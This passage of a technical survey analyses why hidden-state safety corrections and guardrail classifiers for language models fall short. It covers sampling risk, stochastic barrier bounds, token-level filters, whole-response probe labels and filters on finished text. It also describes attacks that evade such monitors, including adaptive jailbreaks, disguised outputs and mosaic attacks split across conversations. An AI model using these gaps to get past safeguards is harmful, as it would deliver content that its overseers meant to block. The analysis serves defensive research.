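| Llama2-7B | 12 | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 1.6% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8 | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 24.8% |

Against the standard attacks, the defence was strongest on Gemma, where it should have been weakest if every additional layer gave the model another chance to restore the harmful content. A comparison of four models that differ in many other ways can't settle the question, but this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that later layers routinely undo the correction.

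On Qwen2-1.5B, Tran and colleagues replaced the neural barriers at this one layer with 14 linear ones, one for each category of harm, and merged those into a single barrier. This reduced the share of harmful answers from 22.8% without a defence to 2.9%, compared with 0.9% for the neural barriers.

A correction at one layer may be enough because it only has to change the first few tokens. Although the stored keys and values can leak a harmful request, they also include those for the start of a refusal once the model has written it, which makes the refusal more likely to continue.

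The defence did much worse against Adaptive Attack on three of the four models. On Gemma, the attack still succeeded 53% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points over repeated runs. These failures could occur because later layers rebuilt the harmful states after correction, or because the barrier never flagged them. A log of the corrections would help distinguish these causes. If an attack succeeds without triggering any correction, the barrier failed to detect it. If it succeeds even though the corrections brought every flagged state inside the learned safe set, the most likely causes are the later layers or the stored keys and values.

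### Correcting the final layer

Correcting the final layer's output prevents rebuilding within the same pass, since no layer follows it. But no layer computes keys and values from the corrected state either, so the correction changes only the next token's probabilities and affects the rest of the answer only through the token the software picks. The next pass uses uncorrected keys and values, and its layers can rebuild the same harmful content. This may be one reason why correcting only the last layer worked worst in LiSeCo's language test.

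The output step can also use directions that the correction did not change. Suppose the final state is $(2, 1.5)$ and a harmful token's score is $x_1 + 2x_2$, which equals 5. Correcting the state to $(0, 1.5)$ lowers that score to 3, but the harmful token remains the most likely if every other token scores below 3.

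## From a safe state to a sampled token

Even if a correction lasts to the final layer and makes every harmful token unlikely, the model may still write one. The final hidden state determines only the probability of each token, and the decoding software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities.

### What the state leaves open

Let $z_i$ be the score of token $i$, and let $\tau$ be the temperature, a setting that makes the draw more or less random. The softmax function gives token $i$ the probability

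$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}.$$

An exponential is never zero, so every token has a positive probability as long as all the scores are finite. Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, and the harmless one scores 9 points higher than the harmful one. At temperature 1, the software picks the harmful token about once in 8,100 draws. The rate is about once in 66 million draws at temperature 0.5 and once in 90 at temperature 2. A correction can widen the gap between the scores, but no finite correction makes the probability exactly zero unless the software rounds it to zero.

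The software applies the temperature after the last layer, so the hidden state is the same at all three temperatures. A probe therefore gives it the same score each time, although the risk at temperature 2 is about 700,000 times the risk at 0.5.

Decoding rules can set a token's probability to zero. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Top-k sampling draws only from the $k$ most likely tokens, and top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability reaches $p$. Suppose four candidates for the next token have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, and the third starts a harmful answer. Greedy decoding and top-k with $k = 2$ both exclude it. Top-p with $p = 0.9$ keeps it, because the first two candidates cover only 85%. Dropping the fourth candidate then raises the third's probability to $10/95$, or about 10.5%.

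Greedy decoding and top-p sampling select tokens by probability, regardless of what text they lead to. If a harmful token is the most likely one, greedy decoding always picks it. LiSeCo's tests used top-p sampling at 0.3, so the toxic text that remained consisted of tokens that the corrected model made likely, not rare draws from far down the list.

A token can also be improbable and still rank high enough to be sampled. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, searched for harmful answers under top-k sampling with $k$ set to 10 or 20. In one experiment, they found a very unlikely token that was consistently among the ten most likely, and once it was sampled, the model wrote a harmful answer.

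### How small chances add up

Suppose each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting an unsafe continuation, and these chances are independent. A 1,000-token answer then stays safe with probability $0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.905$, so about 9.5% of answers of that length become unsafe. The share is about 1% for 100 tokens and 63% for 10,000.

The chances are hardly ever independent in practice. Adding them up gives 10%, which is an upper limit however the chances depend on each other, provided the average chance at each position is 1 in 10,000. Dependence can therefore raise the total only slightly above 9.5%, but it can lower it a lot. For example, if 1% of prompts have a 1% chance at every token and the others have none, the average at the first token is still 1 in 10,000, but only about 1% of answers ever become unsafe. Refusals have a similar effect, because a model that has begun to refuse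 is likely to continue.

The estimate can also be far too low if someone measures the chance at the start of an answer and assumes it stays the same. Suppose each token also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of shifting the answer to a more permissive tone, in which one token in 100 starts an unsafe continuation. The measured chance at the start is still 1 in 10,000, but about 63% of 1,000-token answers become unsafe. The hidden state might show this shift, and a correction at that point could prevent much of the harm.

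The same arithmetic applies to repeated requests. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one in a million chance of a harmful answer. The model would give one harmful answer a day on average. The chance of at least one on a given day is 63%. The paper's approximation suggests 100%, but it works only when the expected number of harmful answers is small.

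If a user sends the same prompt again in a fresh conversation, the model samples a new answer independently of the earlier ones. A prompt with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer therefore has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful answer in 10,000 attempts. This calculation fails if it uses the average chance over many prompts instead of the chance for that prompt, since some prompts may carry almost no risk and others much more than average.

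### Estimating rare harmful answers

Angell and colleagues measured how often checking a single answer misses harmful ones. They took 313 harmful queries from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without adversarial wording, and compared each model's greedy answer with 10,000 answers sampled at temperature 1. The table gives the share of queries for which a judge model rated at least one answer harmful.

| Model | Greedy answer | 10,000 samples |
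|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With so many samples, even a very accurate judge could produce such numbers by mistake. If it flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of perfectly safe queries would get at least one flag. But 82% of Olmo's queries had no flag, so a constant false-alarm rate on its answers could be at most about 1 in 50,000. The rate could still be higher on the other models, whose answers may be harder to judge.

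Sampling 10,000 answers to every query is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They steered the hidden states towards harm to create an unsafe version of the model, sampled answers from that version, and gave each answer a weight. The estimate of the original model's risk for a query $c$ is

$$\hat Q(c) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i \mid c)}{q(x_i \mid c)}\,a(x_i),$$

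where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities of answer $x_i$ under the original and the unsafe model, and $a(x_i)$ is 1 if the judge calls the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original model writes harmful answers with probability 1 in 10,000 and the unsafe version makes each of them 2,000 times as likely, which raises their share to 20%. About 100 of 500 samples will then be harmful, and each counts as $1/2000$. Their weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct 1 in 10,000. Sampling 500 answers from the original model would find nothing harmful 95% of the time.

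The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It can still miss kinds of harm that the unsafe version rarely produces, and the judge's errors carry over into its results.

Rewording a query often changed its risk more than any realistic number of repetitions could. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each query. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst paraphrase. Asking the original question 100,000 times would have about a 9% chance of producing at least one harmful answer, less than asking the worst paraphrase once. A single prompt's risk is a poor guide to a model's risk in use. But Angell and colleagues used 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases to accurately predict the worst risks among the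 rest.

Nazeri and colleagues prove a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer rather than estimating it. The possible answers to a prompt form a tree in which each branch adds a token. A path to a harmful answer through tokens with probabilities 0.001, 0.5 and 0.8 adds their product, $0.0004$, to the total risk. Paths the search hasn't found can only increase that total, so the sum over the harmful paths found so far can't exceed the true probability. The method assumes that once a text becomes harmful, it stays harmful whatever follows.

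In one test, Llama 3.2 3B received a request for the ingredients of an explosive, with top-k at 10, and any answer that named one of three listed chemicals counted as harmful. With a budget of 1,000 tokens at temperature 1, the search proved that the probability of a harmful answer was at least 4 in 10 million. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful answer and gave a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 5.2%. At temperature 0.2, the proven minimum was only about $4 \times 10^{-19}$, although the model starts from the same hidden state. The true probabilities may be much higher than these minimums. The keyword list is also a crude definition of harm, since it counts an answer that mentions a chemical only in a warning.

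The search follows a direction in the hidden states, the difference between the average states for harmful and harmless answers. If that direction is a poor guide to harm, the search finds fewer harmful branches, so the minimum is lower but still true. An invariance guarantee, however, can be false if the probe is wrong.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers still rarer outputs, with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, where ordinary sampling is infeasible. One approach splits the event into a series of more likely steps. If an output has to pass nine score levels in turn, and one in ten of the outputs that get to each level pass it, the probability of passing all nine is $0.1^9$, or one in a billion. Estimating each one-in-ten probability takes far fewer samples than estimating the one-in-a-billion probability directly.

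None of these measurements covers a model with barrier corrections. Tran and colleagues say their evaluation was deterministic for methods that have no learning step, which seem to include the undefended models. Their attack success rates therefore probably describe greedy answers. If so, the rate of zero they report for Gemma-2-9B is weak evidence of what 10,000 samples per prompt would show.

### Jumps between tokens

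The classical barrier theorem also does not apply to random draws, because it assumes continuous motion. Each new token moves the hidden state in a single jump, so $b$ can go from 2 after one token to $-3$ after the next, and a controller cannot act in between.

Shortening the time step usually reduces a filter's error between updates, but text generation can't use steps shorter than one token. Singh and colleagues estimate this error at roughly the length of the step, but they measure time across the model's layers rather than across tokens.

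A condition on the average motion doesn't rule out such jumps either. Suppose $b$ is now 1, and the next token raises it to 1.1 with probability 99.9% and lowers it to $-3$ with probability 0.1%. On average $b$ rises to about 1.10, so the state seems to be moving further into the safe set, but one draw in 1,000 takes it well outside.

BarrierSteer computes its correction at layer 20 after the software has drawn the token and added it to the prefix. The correction can change the next token but can't remove the one that caused the jump. If the software shows each token as soon as it is drawn, the user sees that token before the correction happens, which is too late if the token completes the harmful text. The software could hold back the last few tokens and discard them when the next state falls outside the learned safe set. This would delay the answer, and the invariance theorems don't cover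 changes to the text.

### Bounding the chance of leaving

Control engineers have a version of the barrier argument for systems with random jumps, which limits the probability of leaving the safe set instead of ruling it out. It is easiest to state with a danger score $B$ that is never negative and grows as the state becomes less safe, the opposite of the earlier $b$. Let $B_t$ be its value after $t$ tokens. Suppose that, whatever has happened so far, its expected value rises by at most $c$ at the next token:

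$$\mathbb{E}[B_{t+1} \mid \text{everything up to } t] \;\le\; B_t + c.$$

Then the chance that $B$ reaches a level $\lambda$ at any point within $T$ tokens satisfies

$$P\Big(\max_{t \le T} B_t \ge \lambda\Big) \;\le\; \frac{B_0 + cT}{\lambda}.$$

*Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2018) gives this result for $\lambda = 1$. The proof uses a supermartingale, a random quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current one, such as the money of a gambler who plays only fair or unfavourable games. If the gambler starts with £1, never goes into debt and stops on reaching £20, the chance of reaching £20 is at most 1 in 20, since a higher chance would make the average final amount more than £1.

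The danger score $B_t$ may rise by up to $c$ per step on average, so the proof adds an allowance for the remaining steps, giving $M_t = B_t + c(T - t)$. The allowance falls by $c$ at each step, so $M$ is a supermartingale. It starts at $B_0 + cT$, and it is at least $\lambda$ whenever $B$ is. The gambler's limit, known as Ville's inequality, then gives the bound.

For example, if the danger score $B$ starts at 0.02, $c$ is 0.0001, and a score of 1 counts as unsafe, the chance of reaching 1 is at most 5% over 300 tokens and 12% over 1,000. At 9,800 tokens the bound reaches 100% and is no longer informative. The earlier calculation with independent chances is the special case where $B$ is 0 until an unsafe continuation starts and 1 afterwards. With the same $c$, the bound is then 10% over 1,000 tokens, close to the exact 9.5%.

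*Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) and *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) apply the same reasoning to the usual barrier condition, in which $b$ is positive on the safe set. If the expected next value of $b$ is at least a fraction $r$ of the current one, and $b$ never exceeds $b_{\max}$, the chance of leaving within $T$ steps is at most

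$$1 - \frac{b_0}{b_{\max}}\,r^{T}.$$

BarrierSteer's main setting, $\alpha = 0.01$, corresponds roughly to $r = 0.99$. Even if its condition held on average at every token and the state started at the safest possible point, this bound would be 95% after 300 tokens. The actual chance may be far lower, but proving a limit of 5% this way would require $b$ to lose no more than about 0.017% of its value per token on average.

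To apply either bound to a language model, an engineer would need a danger score that is at least $\lambda$ for every unsafe text. This is the soundness requirement again, which a random version of the theorem doesn't remove. The engineer would also need a value of $c$ that holds after every prefix the model could reach, with the corrections and the decoding rule in place. *Finite-time Safety and Reach-avoid Verification of Stochastic Discrete-time Systems* (2024) points out that this type of bound relies on the strong assumption that the system never leaves the set of states the analysis covers.

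For a single prefix, the expected rise is a finite sum. With top-k sampling at $k = 30$, the software could run the model on each of the 30 possible next tokens, compute the danger scores, and average them, weighted by each token's probability. But the number of possible prefixes grows up to thirtyfold with every token, so no one can check them all.

A weaker requirement is more realistic. *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control* (2019) obtained tighter bounds in its experiments by letting the limit on the expected value depend on the current state. For a language model, one could sample many answers, compute the expected rise at every token, and add up the rises within each answer, counting any expected fall as zero. The average of these totals can replace $cT$ in the bound, by the same supermartingale argument. The result would hold for prompts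 of the kind sampled, up to sampling error.

If the engineer is sampling answers anyway, it's simpler to have the text scorer judge them and count the failures. The barrier calculation's one advantage is that it includes dangerous tokens the software could have drawn but didn't, so it might detect a risk of 1 in 100,000 even in a sample with no unsafe answers.

### Filtering tokens instead of states

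A filter that acts on the token probabilities avoids the jump problem. Miyaoka and Inoue (2025), in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, use a function $h$ that scores a text, not a hidden state, and is zero or positive when the text is acceptable. Before the software draws a token, the filter appends each candidate $t$ to the current text $x$ and keeps it only if

$$h(x \oplus t) \;\ge\; \gamma\, h(x),$$

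where $x \oplus t$ is the extended text and $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. If $h(x) = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.4$, the extended text must score at least 0.2. The filter sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest to add up to one. To save time, it goes through the tokens in order of probability and stops when it has found 30 that pass.

If the starting text has a score of zero or more, so does the text after each new token. The proof doesn't require continuous motion or a model of how hidden states change, because the filter checks the actual result of each possible draw. It works at any temperature, but it requires at least one token to pass the filter at every step.

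The guarantee covers only the score $h$. Miyaoka and Inoue state that the filter keeps the text in the desirable set, but this follows only if $h$ correctly separates desirable from undesirable texts, which they acknowledge is hard. Their $h$ comes from a sentiment classifier trained on whole texts, while the filter applies it to unfinished ones such as "It is a".

They tested the filter on Llama 3 8B with the openings of 50 Reddit posts, chosen because the classifier rated the first five tokens positive but the unfiltered continuation non-positive. A separate language model rated how positive the results were. Its average rating was 0.242 without the filter, between 0.350 and 0.385 for values of $\gamma$ from 0 to 0.8, and 0.660 at $\gamma = 1$, where the filter never allows the score to fall. At $\gamma = 1$, the filter also rejected about 10,500 tokens per text instead of a few hundred,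 and one sample ended in a string of cheerful hashtags. So even when a filter enforces one score on the text itself, the text may improve only modestly on another.

Checking every token can also reject harmless text, since a sentence may begin with criticism and end with praise. Miyaoka and Inoue therefore built a version that draws three tokens at a time and discards blocks that fail the test. All of its texts were positive, compared with 70% for a method that picks the better of two blocks. The simpler method also reached 100% when it had five blocks to choose from.

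The filter avoids two sources of error that arise when correcting the hidden state. Its classifier always scores real text, so it never has to judge a state that no text produces, and no later layer can undo the filter's decision. The classifier's false negatives still accumulate over tokens. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting an unsafe continuation and the filter misses 10% of such tokens, the chance per token falls to 1 in 100,000. Over 1,000 independent tokens, the risk falls from 9.5% to 1%.

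*C-SafeGen* (2026) limits the risk for the whole answer instead. A guardrail model, which classifies outputs by risk level, scores the generated text. The method then computes an upper bound on the expected risk that holds with high confidence for a given system configuration. Given a maximum acceptable risk, it can also find the configurations that meet it. This kind of guarantee already accounts for the randomness of sampling, but it limits only the risk as scored by the guardrail, so it doesn't cover harm that the guardrail misses.

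## Harm that exists only across many tokens

Corrections and token filters act while a text is unfinished, but the text scorer scores the finished text. A probe can classify everything written so far correctly and still not predict the final score. That score may also depend on who reads the text and why. For example, an answer that states the adult dose of a painkiller is good advice for an adult who plans to take it, but dangerous for a parent who plans to give it to a small child.

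### Bad prefixes

Engineers who verify software have long asked when a monitor can enforce a rule about a program's whole run by checking one step at a time. They call a rule a "safety property", in a technical sense, if every run that breaks it has a *bad prefix*, an initial stretch after which no continuation could satisfy the rule. "Never write to a closed file" is a safety property, because the first such write completes a bad prefix. For a program that may run forever, "close every file you open" is not a safety property, because the program could always close the file later.

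For a language model, let $U$ be the set of unsafe finished texts. A prefix $s$ is bad if

$$s \,\Vert\, y \in U \quad \text{for every possible continuation } y,$$

where $\Vert$ joins two strings. A method that forbids certain hidden states can prevent an unsafe text only if the bad prefix comes early enough to act on. The hidden state must also contain whatever sets bad prefixes apart from others, or no sound safe set can separate them.

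Every unsafe answer has a bad prefix, meaning one that no continuation can make safe, because nothing can follow the stop token. But the shortest bad prefix is often the whole answer. In "Antibiotics cure colds. Many people believe this, and they are wrong," the first sentence looks like bad medical advice until the second corrects it. In "Never take more than eight tablets a day. That warning is out of date," the first sentence looks like good advice, and the second makes the text unsafe. A third sentence could still withdraw the second, so the text has no bad prefix until it ends.

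A provider could instead require every displayed prefix to be safe on its own, since a user may stop reading at any point. This rule is a safety property by construction, but it prevents the model from stating a false belief before correcting it.

Harmful omissions are harder to prevent. Suppose a user who takes a blood thinner asks about back pain, and the model names a common painkiller, gives the right dose and stops. Every sentence is true, but the answer leaves out that the two drugs together can cause serious bleeding. The model could have added the warning at any point before the stop token, so forbidding every state in which the warning is missing would rule out any answer that gives the dose first. A barrier would have to forbid only stopping before the warning is given, and its probe would have to detect both that the model is about to stop and that the warning is still missing.

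Code shows why the state's contents matter. Line 10 of a program reads a file name from a web form, and line 160 deletes the file with that name. Both lines are ordinary, but together they let any visitor delete files. A conventional program monitor can prevent this with only one extra bit. It sets the bit to 1 when the name arrives from outside, resets it to 0 after the program checks the name, and blocks the deletion while the bit is 1.

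In a language model, the stored keys and values for line 10 are still available when the model writes line 160. But the hidden state at layer 20 contains the origin of the file name only if attention has retrieved it by that layer, and the model may not need to retrieve it to predict the next token. If attention hasn't retrieved it, a probe at that layer can't use it.

### Labels that cover a whole response

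For training, BarrierSteer gives every token in a response the label of the whole response. If an unsafe response has 200 tokens and only 20 are harmful, the other 180 are also labeled "unsafe", even though their own content is harmless.

A probe that flagged exactly the 20 harmful tokens would catch every such response, but it would do badly on this training set. If the set also included one safe response of the same length, the probe's predictions would match only 220 of the 400 labels, or 55%. A probe can score higher by detecting something present throughout the harmful response, such as its topic or a compliant tone.

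When a safe and an unsafe exchange begin with the same harmless words, training a probe with the usual cross-entropy loss pushes its score towards 0.5 throughout the shared opening, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026).

BarrierSteer uses a different loss, which gives an all-or-nothing result. Suppose a state occurs $n_s$ times with a safe label and $n_u$ times with an unsafe one. With a single barrier, its share of the loss is

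$$n_s \max(0, -b) + \lambda\, n_u \max(0,\, b + \varepsilon),$$

where $b$ is the barrier's value at that state, $\varepsilon$ is a margin and $\lambda$ is the extra weight on unsafe examples. Between $b = -\varepsilon$ and $b = 0$ the slope is $\lambda n_u - n_s$. The minimum is therefore at $b = 0$, just inside the safe set, if $\lambda n_u < n_s$, and at $b = -\varepsilon$, outside it, if $\lambda n_u > n_s$. With 100 safe and 60 unsafe occurrences, the opening counts as safe for $\lambda = 1$ and as unsafe for $\lambda = 2$. In the second case the method would tend to correct the opening of all 160 responses. A real network can't choose its value at each state freely, so the outcome would be less clear-cut.

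SaP's general design avoids the problem during training, unlike the version trained against adversarial prompts. Chen and colleagues take one state per text, at the last word, so the label applies to exactly the prefix that produced the state. But SaP's steering algorithm applies the polytope at every token, and nearly all of those states come from unfinished text, while the polytope was trained only on states from the last word of complete texts.

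### The state as a forecast

Tran and colleagues point out that a hidden state carries information about the query and the whole response so far, not just the current token. This gives the methods' defenders a good answer to the complaint about the 180 harmless tokens, because the label can indicate whether a response that begins this way will turn out to be unsafe, instead of describing the current token.

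In their theory, Chen and colleagues treat writing as a decision process in which the state is the entire prefix and the action is the next token. A prefix is acceptable if the expected total of future penalties, with later penalties counting for less, stays within a set limit. A controller needs this forecast because it has to act before the harm is complete. The forecast may be easy for jailbreaks, because an answer that opens by agreeing to a dangerous request is much more likely to become harmful than one that opens with a refusal. BarrierSteer's low attack success rates are consistent with this explanation.

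Forecasts help less when a harmful response starts with an ordinary opening. If 10% of the responses with a certain opening end up unsafe, the best possible score for that opening is 0.1, so a threshold of 0.5 accepts it. The method must then identify the unsafe 10% from a later state. In the code example, the score might not rise until the model has written the deletion.

A forecast also depends on how the model will continue. Suppose a certain kind of response ends unsafely 60% of the time in the undefended model and 5% of the time with corrections. A probe trained on the undefended model's responses still scores these responses 0.6 and triggers corrections.

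One could test the forecasting claim by taking many responses that all comply with the same type of request, scoring each with the probe at its 50th token, and checking whether those scores predict which responses the text scorer will reject. If they don't, the probe is probably detecting compliance or topic.

### Adding up the scores of many tokens

If a single hidden state is weak evidence, a classifier can combine the scores of many. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a system from the AI company Anthropic for protecting its Claude models against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system includes a linear probe whose labels, like BarrierSteer's, apply to whole exchanges. The probe flags exchanges so that the system can block them, but it doesn't correct hidden states.

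Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to the training. They average the probe's raw score over a window of 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't flag an entire exchange. They also weight the loss at each position $t$ by

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}},$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score and $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. Take the response with 180 harmless and 20 harmful tokens, let the averaged score be $-4$ at the harmless positions and $3$ at the harmful ones, and set $\tau = 1$ as they did. The harmless positions, which would make up 90% of an unweighted loss, now get 0.8% of the weight. The probe can score the opening as harmless at almost no cost, even though its label is "harmful". In a safe response of 200 tokens, a single position with a score of 3 would get about 85% of the weight, so training strongly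 discourages false alarms.

A probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 missed roughly 1.4% of attacks in a test on about 7,000 exchanges from people paid to break the defences. Probes trained with both changes did best, and those trained with neither did worst. These results show that labels for whole exchanges can be used to train a useful detector if the loss allows for harmless stretches. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the 1.4% figure may understate the attacks' success, because an attack counted as blocked if the probe flagged it at any point, even after most of the harmful answer had appeared.

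Averaging also delays the alarm. If the raw score jumps from $-4$ to $3$ when the harmful passage begins, the 16-token average first exceeds zero at the tenth harmful token. A harmful passage of only four tokens never raises the average above $-2.25$. In practice, the software replaces the window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, which takes less computation but has the same trade-off.

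*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) sets out a scheme that covers most such detectors, in which the detector transforms the state at each position and then combines the results into one score. The simplest version averages the results over all positions. For the 200-token response, the mean is $-3.3$, and in a longer text the same 20 harmful tokens would hardly affect the mean.

Averaging scores cannot reveal harm that is absent from the individual scores. If the probe gives both lines of the unsafe program a score of $-4$, every weighted average of the two is $-4$. Aggregation can help only if the state at one of the lines reflects their combination.

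More precise labels are another option, but it's often unclear which tokens to mark as harmful. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) compares several ways of choosing them. One has a strong language model delete words from a response until it is harmless, then marks the deleted words. Another marks tokens that a safety-trained model finds much less likely, or much more likely, than an uncensored counterpart does. A cruder rule did best in a preliminary test. It marks the content words of a harmful response and skips function words such as "the" and "of". For the unsafe program, the deletion method could mark either line, since removing either one makes the program safe.

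### Checks on the finished text

The most direct remedy is to score the complete text before delivering any of it. The scorer can then account for the negation, the missing warning and both lines of code. In barrier terms, the step to control is delivery. If the software delivers only texts that the scorer accepts, no rejected text reaches the user, and proving this requires no assumptions about hidden states.

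However, at 50 tokens a second, holding back the text until the whole answer is checked makes a user wait 20 seconds for the first word of a 1,000-token answer. *Kelp* (2025), which proposes a faster monitor based on hidden states, objects to this delay and also warns that users may read unsafe content before a check on the finished response removes it. Holding the text back prevents the second problem, and the delay hardly matters for a program that nobody will run until it is complete.

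*FreoStream* (2026) gives the usual formal set-up for streaming monitors. A guardrail judges each token as the model generates it, based on the request and the text so far, and stops the model at the first token it judges unsafe. This is a bad-prefix rule, so it has the same difficulty with negations. *FreoStream* reports that such guardrails often refuse sensitive but harmless content.

Even a check on the finished text has theoretical limits. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) considers filters that replace any impermissible output with a permissible one. When the output is a program, by Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour is acceptable. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem assumes unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real computers. Predicting what programs do is still hard in practice.

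Their other result concerns disguised text. Suppose a user can instruct the model to rewrite its output by any reversible rule that the user knows how to undo, and that a disguised harmful text counts as harmful whenever its reader can recover the original. Any harmless-looking string could then be a harmful one in disguise, so a filter that has the output but not the rule must accept everything or reject everything.

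This is a worst-case result, and its assumptions leave room for practical defences. Models often follow complicated rewriting rules badly. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, two attacks that disguised both the request and the answer cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. A filter can also have access to the conversation in which the user set the rule. Glukhov and colleagues say that their strict impossibility result doesn't cover filters that combine inputs with outputs, and that they didn't consider methods based on internal representations. The result therefore doesn't apply to methods such as BarrierSteer, since a hidden state can reflect the user's instructions. Glukhov and colleagues add that reliable detection would be hard to guarantee for these methods too.

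Cunningham and colleagues tested the value of context by replacing separate checks on the prompt and the output with an *exchange classifier*, which judges the output together with the prompt. The older system had 13 serious failures in about 695,000 attempts, and the exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000. At the older system's rate, about four failures would be expected in 226,000 attempts, and there would be two or fewer about a fifth of the time by chance. Two later systems that also judged outputs in context had 6 failures in 767,000 attempts. The three newer systems therefore had 8 failures in total, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. This is stronger evidence that context helps, although the protected models and some of the target questions had also changed.

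The last of these systems screens all traffic with the linear probe and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. It flagged 0.05% of queries in a month-long trial on real traffic.

### Harm spread over several responses

Some harm arises only from several texts together. Suppose a company's chatbot may reveal average salaries but not individual ones. A user learns in one conversation that a team of five earns £40,000 on average, and in another that four of the five earn £38,000 on average. The fifth person must earn $5 \times 40{,}000 - 4 \times 38{,}000 = £48{,}000$. Each answer is permissible, so a perfect scorer would accept both.

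Glukhov and colleagues call requests of this kind mosaic prompts. The user splits a forbidden text into permissible parts, obtains each part in a separate conversation and assembles them. This works only if the user knows how to ask for each part and how the parts fit together, and if the parts contain something the user didn't already know. Single letters, for example, reveal nothing, because only someone who already has the text could put them in order. Glukhov and colleagues say that the practical risk has to be assessed case by case.

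Hidden-state methods cannot solve this problem when a user collects the parts of something harmful in separate conversations. Each conversation starts a new prefix, and the same prefix produces the same hidden state whether or not the user already has the other parts, so no probe of that state can tell whether the user has them.

A follow-up paper puts a number on the damage. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure how much a set of responses raises an attacker's confidence in the correct answer to a forbidden question. If the confidence is $p_0$ before and $p_1$ after, the leakage is

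$$p_1 \ln \frac{p_1}{p_0}.$$

A ninefold rise from 0.1 to 0.9 gives 1.98, but a ninefold rise from 0.001 to 0.009 gives only 0.02, because the attacker is still almost certainly wrong.

They then prove that if a defence limits the expected leakage of each response to $\varepsilon$, the total over $k$ responses is at most $k\varepsilon$ plus a term for the dependence between responses. That term is zero if, for example, the responses are independent once the attacker's initial beliefs are fixed, but it can also be larger than $k\varepsilon$. In the salary example, an attacker learns nothing about the fifth person from the average for the other four alone, and little from the average for all five alone, so nearly all the leakage comes from combining the two.

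The paper also gives a defence that meets the limit. For each request, the defence returns either the model's real answer or an empty one. The probability of returning the real answer is $\varepsilon$ divided by the largest expected leakage from any single response, capped at 1. If the largest leakage is 2 and the provider wants a total of at most 0.1 over ten independent responses, $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and the defence returns the real answer 0.5% of the time. A more general theorem shows that any defence with such a limit also restricts what honest users can learn, unless their questions have little to do with the forbidden ones or the answers point towards harmless conclusions. All these results assume that the provider can list the forbidden questions, describe what attackers might already believe and calculate the worst case, which nobody can do for a general-purpose chatbot.

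In the experiments, a small attacking model put harmless-looking sub-questions to a larger one and used the replies to answer multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge. The researchers chose multiple-choice questions that Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged when they were asked directly, and they used the same classifier to check every prompt and reply in the attack. With Mistral-7B as the attacker, average leakage on biology questions was 0.95, compared with 0.43 for a standard jailbreak, and the classifier raised 0.34 flags per attack instead of 1.15. On chemistry questions, the difference in leakage for this attacker could have been due to chance. The experiment measures a small model's confidence in test answers, which is quite different from a person's ability to do harm, but it shows that filters on single responses can miss most of what an attacker gains.

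### A barrier for dialogues

Within one conversation, a defence can at least keep track of what came before. Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, apply the barrier function to turns instead of tokens. A separate, much smaller model turns each query into a vector $u_k$, so the method doesn't use the language model's hidden states. A trained network then updates a summary of the dialogue, $x_k = f(x_{k-1}, u_k)$. A second network, the safety predictor $h(x_{k-1}, u_k)$, estimates whether the next response will be unsafe. The filter blocks the query if $h + \eta \ge 0$, where $\eta$ is a margin.

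Their definition of invariance is stricter than requiring each response to be safe. A response belongs to the invariant set only if no reasonable next query could lead the model to an unsafe response. For example, a summary of how heist films work may be safe to read but fall outside the set because one follow-up question could lead the model to plan a robbery. This definition is closer to what a safe state should mean than a label based only on the text so far.

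The theorem requires the safety predictor to stay negative for the worst reasonable query at each turn. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the set of such queries is hard to determine, so they assume that the attack queries in their data are the worst ones. In use, the filter checks only the query that arrives. The summary $x_k$ also depends only on the user's queries, so it is the same whether the model gives a revealing answer or a guarded one. They address this by assuming that responses are consistent from run to run, although they sampled at a temperature of 0.7 in their experiments.

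The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B under three attacks that approach the harmful request over several turns.

| | No barrier | $\eta = 0$ | $\eta = 0.001$ |
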